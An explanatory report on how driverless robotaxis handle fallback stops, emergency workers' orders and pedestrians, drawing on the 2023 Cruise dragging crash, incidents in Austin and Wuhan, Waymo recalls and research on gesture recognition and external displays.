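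J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the result happens to be acceptable. To perform one, the vehicle would have to perceive its surroundings, estimate the risk and choose its path accordingly.

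A simple model shows what it has to weigh:

expected harm = risk of reaching the stopping place + (harm per minute of standing there × minutes until the vehicle moves)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stopped in its lane causes 1 unit of harm per minute and a car at the kerb causes 0.1. Pulling over adds an expected 5 units of harm because the car has a damaged sensor and must cross a cycle lane. If help comes in 3 minutes, staying in the lane causes 3 units of harm and pulling over causes 5.3. If help takes two hours, staying causes 120 and pulling over causes 17. Staying is better only if help arrives within about 5.6 minutes, so the right choice depends on how quickly the company can recover its cars.

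### Getting the vehicle moving again

Many stopped cars eventually drive on by themselves, as most did in the San Francisco power outage. If a car can't, remote staff can send it guidance or, at some companies, drive it remotely at low speed. If that fails, the company has to send a field crew to drive the car away, or a tow truck if it can't be driven.

A field crew takes time to arrive. The first crew took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the Cruise crash described below. Police officers and firefighters often can't wait that long, so they may get in and drive the car themselves. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, described body-camera video of a Dallas County deputy constable driving an empty Waymo car that had been blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building.

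### The assumption behind the stop

According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), these fallbacks are based on the assumption that a vehicle creates less risk when it moves less. This is often true. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and a car that can't see properly should not keep driving.

But the assumption covers only collisions that the vehicle might cause, and it requires everyone else to be able to adapt to an obstacle in the road. An ambulance on a narrow street may be unable to get past, and a passenger in the middle lane of a fast road may have no safe way out. If someone is under the car, stopping is right, but the car must then stay where it is.

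### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured but survived, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined both firms' findings into one timeline.

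The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

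| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 before | She crosses the Cruise car's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, predicting that she will be clear |
| 4.8 before | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 before | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
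| 0.78 before | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 after | It detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good |

In a statement released with the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, but companies often cite faster reactions as a reason to prefer automated cars.

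The car's collision detector wrongly registered a side impact. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the software had already lost track of her. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software didn't recognise them.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a collision classed as minor, travelling up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. The car stopped after 20 feet only because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the car treated the slip as a fault in its own motion. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

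Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her. One operator recalled seeing her "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, while another saw the car pulling over. These accounts come from a Cruise employee's interview notes because Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. If the notes are accurate, the staff could see that something terrible had happened, but the car had already moved without waiting for them.

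A bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Emergency crews arrived after about eight minutes and used the car's communication link to tell the remote staff to keep the car still.

Cruise initially classified the crash as minor. One of its field contractors saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, but the company's leaders did not learn the significance of this that night. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew this by the time Cruise briefed regulators later that day.

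### What Cruise told regulators

Before meeting NHTSA on 3 October, Cruise's team discussed the dragging, which a deputy general counsel considered their "biggest issue candidly". They decided to play the full video and wait for questions. At the meeting, the video kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. Its first two written reports left out the dragging, even though the agency's rules required details of what happened after a crash.

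California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, but San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm interviewed no regulators, and Koopman recommends assuming that the report, which Cruise commissioned to regain trust, presents the company as favourably as possible. Cruise's dealings with the press are harder to excuse, because it kept telling journalists that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, even when senior communications staff knew that it had moved again.

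NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. Eight days later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

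Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those stops may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, the attempt to keep cars from blocking traffic helped cause a much worse fallback failure.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger nearby ended up sideways across the road in front of an ambulance that had its lights flashing.

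Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car had found the road blocked and begun a U-turn, then briefly yielded when the ambulance appeared. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the car inched forward without clearing the way. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system, then got in and drove it away. The man who had ordered the ride estimated that the car blocked emergency vehicles for "a couple of minutes", according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*.

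Robert Luckritz, who heads the local emergency medical service, did not believe that the delay had affected any patient. He pointed out that crews arrived within 57 seconds and that more than 20 units responded. That was the arrival time of the first crews, not of the ambulance behind the Waymo car, but with so many units responding he may well be right. The same delay would be riskier in a city with only one ambulance nearby.

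If Waymo's account is correct, the car was yielding, not performing a fallback stop. Yielding to an ambulance normally helps it pass, but a car that yields halfway through a U-turn can block the whole street.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service had stopped in the road and could not move. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

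Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights, while traffic passed on both sides. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers could open their doors but were afraid to get out into the fast traffic. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

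One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The passenger had only just set off and could walk away.

The police initially blamed a system failure. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by early September, so the claim about the cloud servers remains unconfirmed.

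The explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, the design has a serious weakness. Stopping may be acceptable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street. But when a shared fault disconnects a whole fleet, every car stops and remote staff can't reach any of them to move them. The company then has to send a field crew to each car, on roads jammed by the stopped cars.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in some suburban districts in August. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle lost connections and failed remote assistance with on-board systems.

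### What a list of incidents can show

Tandon and colleagues sorted 11 publicly reported problems by the part of the driving system that failed: perception (recognising what is there), planning (deciding what to do) and control (carrying it out). A problem can fall under more than one part.

| Type of failure | Entries with this label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
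| Planning | 6 | During severe weather in Austin, cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp |
| Control | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets |

The categories help engineers because a car that fails to recognise an ambulance needs a different fix from one that recognises it but chooses a bad place to stop. They are less clear in practice. Tandon and colleagues classify the North Beach stoppage as a control problem, but their proposed fix, making disabled cars pull over before they stop, also involves planning.

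They also attribute the additional harm in the Cruise crash to a sudden stop, but the pullover caused the dragging. A company that made its cars stop less often to prevent another such crash would be addressing the wrong cause.

The counts can't show how often each type of failure occurs. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing in the California legislature, and some describe repeated behaviour instead of one event. A car that blocks an ambulance at a mass shooting is also more likely to be filmed than one that pulls neatly into a side street. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need the total number of fallback stops, including the uneventful ones, and the number of miles driven. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

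### Better stops and faster recoveries

Companies could program cars to stop where they would affect other people least. A map could mark fire-station exits, tram tracks and narrow streets as places to avoid, and a car that can still drive could leave a ring road before stopping. This would help most in a failure like Wuhan's, provided the car can do it without a connection. It would help little if the car had lost its steering or sensors.

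When a car stops in a bad place, recovering it faster shortens the harm. Field crews stationed around a city can deal with a few cars at a time, but no company is likely to keep a hundred crews waiting for a rare fleet-wide failure. Recovery therefore can't replace a fallback in which the car moves itself out of the way.

Manual release lets emergency workers move a car without waiting for the company. It worked in Austin, where local crews train for stopped driverless vehicles, but moving the car took an officer away from a mass shooting. The car also needs controls that a person can use and safeguards to keep thieves from using them. In July 2026 NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers and demanded a solution from companies, as Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*. New Texas regulations will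 require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should stay still until it knows where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even if it blocks traffic. Of these improvements, this one has the strongest case, because it applies only to the small share of stops that follow a collision, and in San Francisco remote staff were watching within five seconds.

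The check will work only if remote staff can see under and around the car, and if the car stays stopped when the view is unclear. Cruise's engineers raised the possibility of grounding the fleet until they could improve its detection of people under or near the car. The company's leaders declined, calling the crash an extremely rare event.

Emergency workers also need a reliable way to stop a car from moving. At the Cruise crash, while the pedestrian was still under the car, they had to tell remote staff several times to keep it parked and power it down.

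## Police, firefighters and road workers

A police officer at a junction can wave traffic through a red light, hold it at a green one, or send it into a lane it would not normally use. Firefighters, road workers and crossing guards can also take control of a road. Tandon and colleagues point out that the rules then come from a person and can change at any moment. Engineers train driverless cars mostly for roads with fixed rules, and the training data contains few of these exceptions.

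To follow a person's order, a car has to recognise that the person has authority and understand the gesture or words. It must then obey the order, even against signals and lane markings, until someone lifts it.

### How a car can get an order wrong

Human drivers recognise authority from several clues at once, such as a uniform, flashing lights, barricades and the way someone stands in the road. No single clue is enough, because a road worker and a cyclist may wear the same fluorescent jacket, and a detective may direct traffic in a suit. An autonomous car that mistakes an officer for an ordinary pedestrian will avoid hitting them but ignore their signals. It may also mistake a pedestrian for an officer and obey a wave meant for a friend.

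Gestures are ambiguous too. An officer may raise one hand to stop the left lane while beckoning the right lane forward, so the car has to work out which lane each gesture is for. Officers also shout and improvise. Tandon and colleagues describe several cases in which cars stopped in traffic and police could not get them to move without contacting the company's remote staff.

A car may understand an order but give it too little priority. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, possibly because they fail to recognise the zone or because they put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. Better detection of cones and workers would correct only the first fault.

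Sometimes an order conflicts with the limits on where the car may drive. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if a police detour leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car must either refuse and block the detour or obey and leave its operational design domain. A remote assistant could look for another route, but the officer would have to hold up traffic in the meantime.

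Hogan, a motoring journalist, describes his first encounter with a rolling roadblock, in which a highway patrol car weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. He found it confusing but slowed down and stayed behind, because he knew that drivers shouldn't overtake a police car that is blocking the road, even if he didn't know what the manoeuvre was called. The Waymo car that encountered a rolling roadblock in November tried to get past.

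A driverless car can obey a police order to stop but fail to stay stopped. In San Francisco in 2022, police pulled over a driverless car that was travelling at night without headlights. It stopped, moved forward briefly after the officer walked away, and stopped again with its hazard lights on. The car may have been looking for a better place to stop, but a human driver would know that a traffic stop isn't over when the officer walks away. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the car needed to understand spoken instructions, but this would have helped only if the officer had told it to stay.

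### The collision of 8 May 2026

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, number 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car-news site AutoSpies, summarises the filing. Officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward despite the order to stop and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

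The car had detected the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and stopped. It then wrongly treated the order as over when it could no longer detect the officer. It also classed the junction as clear although an obstruction hid part of the traffic. Police often direct traffic because drivers can't see everything they need to, so a road that looks clear is a poor reason to ignore an officer's signal.

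In the school-bus defect described in NHTSA's 2025 recall report, the cars also stopped and then set off too soon. The software moved the cars for different reasons in the two cases, but both times it determined that the car could go while an order to stop was still in effect.

The simplest remedy is to keep the order in force until the officer, or someone else with authority, waves the car on. But officers eventually leave, and a car that never saw them go could wait indefinitely. If an officer is equally likely to leave at any moment, then

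chance that the officer has left = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where t is how long the officer has been out of sight and T is how long officers stay on average. Suppose that T is 30 minutes. After five seconds out of sight, the chance that the officer has left is about 0.3%, so the car should stay where it is. After ten minutes it is 28%, and the car has good reason to ask a remote assistant. It can also look for other evidence, such as whether the traffic lights have come back on or the police car has gone.

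Waymo began sending corrected software to its cars in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the collision, according to The Straits Times. It filed the recall on 19 November. In the school bus case, Waymo had finished installing its fix eight weeks after the first known incident, though hand signals may be the harder engineering problem. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

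In a statement to Engadget, Waymo called this recall and the one over closed freeway lanes "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo did not explain in the statement how a car now decides that an order has ended, so readers cannot tell from it whether the update deals with the general problem or only with officers who disappear for a second or two.

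### What research on gestures has achieved

One system that Tandon and colleagues review uses a convolutional neural network, software that learns to recognise patterns in images, to interpret traffic controllers' gestures. It recognised the gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. A car at 25 mph travels about 7 metres in that time, which is acceptable if the controller is visible from far enough away.

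At 97% accuracy, an officer who directs 500 driverless cars in an evening would see about 15 of them misread a signal. The average also doesn't separate errors that cause delays, such as mistaking "go" for "stop", from errors that may cause crashes, such as mistaking "stop" for "go". Researchers tested the system under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, so its accuracy on a real street could be much lower.

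It is also unclear how well such systems work in bad weather, in smoke, or when something partly hides the officer. In July 2026, Zoox recalled vehicles over smoke at an emergency scene. Smoke can hide the person giving the order, and it can also reflect a lidar's light and look like a solid object.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, might help a car interpret a whole scene, for instance by connecting an officer's wave with the fire engine parked behind them. Tandon and colleagues report that these models still struggle to interpret pedestrians' moving gestures and to reason about them in context. The models are also less reliable in settings that differ from their training data, as emergency scenes usually do.

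For spoken orders, researchers have built datasets such as Talk2Car and doScenes, which match written instructions with driving scenes. Models trained on such data can find the object that an instruction mentions or plan a path from a command such as "follow behind the red car". Researchers have tested them in simulations or constrained environments, and most of the systems treat every instruction as valid and clear. At an emergency scene, a firefighter shouting over a siren may give an incomplete order, and a second firefighter may give a different one at the same time.

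Some commercial robotaxis can respond to police gestures, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD that Tandon and colleagues cite. The May collision suggests that tests should also cover what the car does after the signal. A tester could have an officer stop a car, drive a lorry between them, and check whether the car is still waiting when the officer reappears.

Giving cars information about a work zone before they arrive can also help road workers. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange provides a common digital format for lane closures and detours, but coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part. Cars must also still recognize workers' signals at the site, since a worker may turn a sign from "slow" to "stop" every few minutes.

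### How emergency workers reach the company

If a car does not respond to a gesture, an emergency worker can speak to the company's remote staff through the car's audio system. An officer did this in Austin when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, but he then had to drive the Waymo away himself. Talking to remote staff works best when the car only needs to stay still, as after the Cruise crash.

Police and fire dispatchers can also call the company, though San Francisco's dispatchers spent long periods on hold during the power outage. The 30-second limit in California's new law covers only how quickly a person answers, so a company could meet it while its car kept blocking the road.

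Driving the car away by hand avoids the wait, but an emergency worker has to know how to do it and be sure that the software has released the controls and will not start driving again while they are climbing in. Austin's crews train for this. Training gets harder as more companies enter a city, because each may use different doors, controls and telephone numbers, and a firefighter may not encounter a particular model until months after the course.

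Officials can also ask a company to keep its whole fleet away from an area. Under the same California law, a company that receives an electronic notice of this kind has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This is the most useful of the methods at a large fire, because it deals with cars that have not yet arrived and doesn't occupy anyone at the scene. It does little for a car already stuck there. In a fast emergency such as a shooting, the first ambulances may arrive before anyone has drawn a boundary on a map.

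Tandon and colleagues argue that emergency workers make decisions within seconds, so any method that goes through a remote operator is too slow for some situations. They are right when a car is blocking an ambulance, but a car that responds directly to people in the street is also open to mistakes and tricks that a remote operator might catch.

### What it costs police and fire departments

San Francisco's transport agency has complained that robotaxis blocked fire stations, entered emergency scenes, behaved unpredictably near crews and were complicated to take over manually. At a 2024 hearing, California lawmakers heard about a driverless car that drove away from police during a traffic stop. In Hollywood in 2025, a pavement delivery robot paused while crossing a road and blocked a fire engine on its way to an emergency.

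Even a small amount of staff time can matter when it is taken up during an emergency. San Francisco's dispatchers spent about a third of one eight-hour shift on calls with Waymo during the outage, on an evening when many other people needed them. An officer at a shooting may spend only two minutes moving a car, but those two minutes could matter a great deal.

These reports are too inconsistent to add up to a total for all departments. A busy crew may not write down a short delay, and a department that has asked its staff to report robotaxi incidents will record more of them than one that hasn't. For comparison, departments would also need to know how often human drivers get in their way, but they have less reason to log those cases because they can tell the driver to move.

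Waymo usually replies that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, accepts this, citing an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes that must be reported to police. But he points out that crash statistics don't count cars that block emergency workers. A robotaxi can delay an ambulance for ten minutes without hitting anything, so both the company and the fire chief may be right.

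In July 2026 NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, shortly after warning companies about interference with emergency workers. Tsipursky wants the tests to include situations where a person's directions conflict with the normal rules. Companies would have to show what the car does when its software cannot determine the right action, and how an authorised person can override the car. This demand is sensible because police and firefighters can stage many of these situations on a closed road without seeing the company's software.

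### Could an impostor direct a driverless car?

A car that obeys hand signals might obey someone who has no right to give them. Hogan asks what would happen if a person who isn't a police officer waved a robotaxi through a red light, though he gives no example of this happening. Human drivers can be fooled in the same way, but a trick that works on one robotaxi will probably work on every other one with the same software.

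Tandon and colleagues propose that the software estimate two things separately, how likely it is to have read the gesture correctly and how likely the person is to have authority. It would pass both estimates to the part of the system that plans the car's path. How sure the car should be depends on the harm that each mistake would cause. It should obey when

p > F / (F + R)

where p is the probability that the order is genuine and the car has understood it, F is the harm from obeying a false order, and R is the harm from ignoring a real one.

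If obeying a false "stop" causes 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real one causes 50, the car should stop when p, the probability that the order is real, is above about 2%. That means stopping for almost anyone who seems to be directing traffic. If obeying a false wave through a red light causes 50 units of harm and ignoring a real one causes 2, the car should go only when p is above about 96%. If the car estimates a 97% chance that it has read the gesture correctly and a 90% chance that the person has authority, and the two estimates are independent, p is only 87%. The car should then wait and contact a remote assistant, who can look for a police car or telephone the dispatch centre.

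A car can reduce the harm from a false "go" signal by moving slowly and continuing to check for crossing traffic. It should do this even when the officer is real, since officers also make mistakes. But this protection is limited. In the May collision, the car's sensors did not detect the other vehicle in time.

Stopping for almost anyone would also let a stranger trap a passenger by standing in front of the car with a raised hand. Robotaxis already stop for people in their path, so obeying gestures adds only a little to this risk, but an impostor in a fluorescent jacket could hold a car for longer and from a safer distance. Passengers therefore need a quick way to reach remote staff, who can judge whether the person outside is really directing traffic.

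An impostor could also phone the company, pretending to be a police officer, and might persuade staff to stop or unlock a car. A false emergency notice could clear every robotaxi from a neighbourhood. Calls and electronic notices are easier to protect than hand signals, because the company can call back on the dispatch centre's known number and accept notices only from accounts it has verified. These checks must fit within the 30 seconds and two minutes that the law allows.

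## Pedestrians, passengers and pavement robots

Unlike a police officer, a pedestrian can't order a car to stop. At some crossings a traffic light determines who goes first, but at an unmarked crossing, or on a street without separate space for walking and driving, the pedestrian and the driver have to work it out in a few seconds.

### How people settle who goes first

Pedestrians mostly judge a car by how it moves. According to *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026), they consider whether it is braking or speeding up, the gaps between vehicles, traffic density, and the time to collision, which is how soon the car would reach them if nothing changed. A car 40 metres away would arrive in 6 seconds at 15 mph and in 3 seconds at 30 mph. Drivers, in turn, can use a pedestrian's position to judge intent, since someone with one foot in the road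 probably means to cross.

Pedestrians are much less likely to gesture to a vehicle than to change their path. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) recorded 304 encounters in places where people and vehicles mix. Pedestrians changed their path in 36% of them, stopped and gave way in 7%, and waved the vehicle through in only 1%. They stared at the vehicle out of curiosity in 42%, so it was probably an unusual sight, and people may react differently to ordinary traffic.

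Eye contact and gestures are most useful when a car's movement is ambiguous. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car that starts to slow down may be giving way, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. It may also be slowing for traffic ahead, a possibility that *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) included in an experiment. A glance at a human driver often resolves the question. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the pedestrian has only the car's movement and any lights or displays it has to go on.

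Pedestrians can often manage without seeing a driver's face. *eHMI*, a review of research on external displays, describes a test on a real road in which researchers used a fake lidar to make a car look autonomous. The car had no external display, yet every pedestrian crossed in front of it without hesitating. However, the test took place just after a roundabout, and the researchers judged hesitation from video rather than measuring it. The test shows that people can manage without a driver's face in an easy case, but not whether they can in harder ones.

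### What happens when the car always gives way

If people know that a car will always stop for them, they have little reason to wait for it. A simple model shows how this could hold up a car. Suppose that pedestrians arrive at random, never give way, and leave the car to wait for a 6-second gap. Its average wait is

mean wait = (e^(λτ) − λτ − 1) / λ

where λ is the number of pedestrians arriving per second and τ is the gap the car needs.

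| Pedestrians per minute | Average wait for the car |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 seconds |
| 30 | 32 seconds |
| 60 | 6.6 minutes |

The car's average wait grows much faster than the number of pedestrians. At 60 pedestrians a minute, it drops from 6.6 minutes to 32 seconds if half of them let the car go first.

Drivers can take advantage of a cautious car too. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders in China complained that other drivers cut in front of robotaxis, expecting them to yield. One said the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes". Riders also said that so much yielding led to frequent hard braking, which made the trip uncomfortable.

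Waymo has responded by making its cars less passive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars become disruptive (*Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). A San Francisco pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo car started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front, while he was still in the crosswalk.

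Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, had a similar complaint. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software estimates whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that the law gives him the right to cross, whatever the software predicts. His count doesn't include the Waymo cars that stopped or the human drivers who didn't, so we can't tell from it whether Waymo's cars fail to stop more often than other traffic.

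Fowler is right about marked crosswalks, where the law determines who goes first, so a car has nothing to negotiate. Waymo has a better case on streets where neither the car nor the pedestrian has clear priority. Even there, assertive driving works by making some people wait, probably the slowest or most nervous.

Crash statistics can't settle this dispute, partly because they don't count pedestrians who step back to avoid a car. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) covered a study in which Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, though differences in which crashes people report to the police may explain some of that.

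### Lights and messages on the outside of the car

Engineers have tried to replace the missing driver's signals with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is any light, display or sound meant for people outside the vehicle. Waymo's cars, for example, display icons on the dome over the roof lidar to show pedestrians that the car is yielding (Waymo, 2024).

Some displays advise the pedestrian, with words such as "Walk" or "Stop", while others describe what the car is doing, with words such as "Braking" or "Driving". Advice is quicker to understand, but if it is wrong, the company has told someone to walk into danger. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) avoided commands for liability reasons and used a Japanese message meaning that the car was not moving. The paper acknowledges that people who had received no instruction might think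 the car had broken down and needed help.

*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of message in virtual reality. The 45 participants tried to cross two lanes in which a driverless car passed every 4 seconds at about 9 mph. In the main trials, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not. Each participant completed 18 trials while the headset tracked where they looked.

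| Cars with displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds |
| Near lane only, describing the car | 8.9 seconds |
| Near lane only, advising the pedestrian | 7.6 seconds |
| Far lane only, either kind | 9.1 to 9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

Displays in one lane helped people decide faster, but displays in both lanes made them slower than having no displays. Participants also reported more mental effort when both lanes had displays. Slower decisions remove the main advantage that displays had in the simpler scenes, though they aren't necessarily worse, since careful people take their time.

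Displays also drew people's attention away from the nearest cars, which would reach them first. When no car had a display, participants spent 17% of their looking time on the far lane before setting off. When only the far cars had displays, this share rose to 27% if the displays gave advice and 34% if they gave descriptions.

Some participants acted on a signal from the wrong car. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking and waiting before dealing with a car that would not stop. The main cause was a display on a yielding car in the other lane. Advice such as "Walk" misled people more often than descriptions did. The advice applies only to the car that displays it, but a pedestrian can easily take it to mean the road is clear.

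The participants were all between 20 and 28, and 41 of the 45 were postgraduates. If they misread two sets of displays at 9 mph, children and older people on a faster road may well do worse. But cars in real traffic would not usually arrive every 4 seconds with conflicting messages, so the experiment probably overstates how often the problem would occur.

One remedy is to link the displays so that cars in both lanes coordinate their signals. Interviews in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggested that linked displays reduced misreadings. However, half the participants took a colour combination that included red as a reinforced warning to be careful, while the other half found it contradictory because red meant stop. Linked displays also can't account for a human driver in the next lane who doesn't intend to stop.

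Colley and colleagues tested a simpler signal, a cyan light band around all four sides of the car that pulses slowly when the car intends to yield. Forty people took part in virtual reality, each as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver. With the light, they felt safer, trusted the automated cars more and found the task less demanding. This held in all three roles and when other people were standing nearby or crossing their path.

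The light doesn't depend on language, and a single design for everyone would be easier to standardise. But the automated car always gave way in the scenes that Colley and colleagues tested, so greater trust was always the right response. Their results can't show what people would do if the light came on and the car kept moving. In the pedestrian scenes, human-driven cars in the far lane didn't stop, so a pedestrian who felt safer because of the light still had to watch for them.

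Even a rare fault would matter in a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each met 100 pedestrians a day and the display was wrong once in 10,000 encounters, 40 people a day would see a false signal. The 2024 study of linked displays repeats a suggestion that pedestrians could learn to spot malfunctions. That is too much to expect of visitors to the city, and especially of children.

Children may misinterpret displays even when they work, and blind people cannot see them. Earlier research by Colley found that people with visual impairments preferred clear speech to other signals. But when several people are waiting, "you can cross" doesn't identify which of them the car has detected. "This car has stopped" is safer because it is true for everyone who hears it, but four cars speaking at once would be hard to follow.

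### Signalling with the brakes

A car can also show that it will yield by slowing early enough for people to notice. Pedestrians already know this signal from ordinary traffic, and everyone on the pavement sees the same one. *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) describes an experiment by Clamann and colleagues in which many participants thought automated cars would need displays, but most appeared to ignore the displays and judge the car by its distance and speed. In the paper's own study, 200 crowdsourced respondents said whether each of several displays meant it was safe to walk, and every design caused some uncertainty or misinterpretation.

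*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) tested different patterns of slowing and approach without relying on a display. When the pattern wasn't designed to discourage crossing, participants crossed in front of the car in 82% of 263 opportunities. This suggests that a car's movement can be enough for pedestrians to decide to cross, though people in a headset know that a virtual car can't injure them.

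Unlike a display, braking reduces the danger as well as signalling an intention. A pedestrian may walk in front of a moving car if its display fails, but a misunderstanding is much less likely to kill anyone if the car has already slowed to 5 mph.

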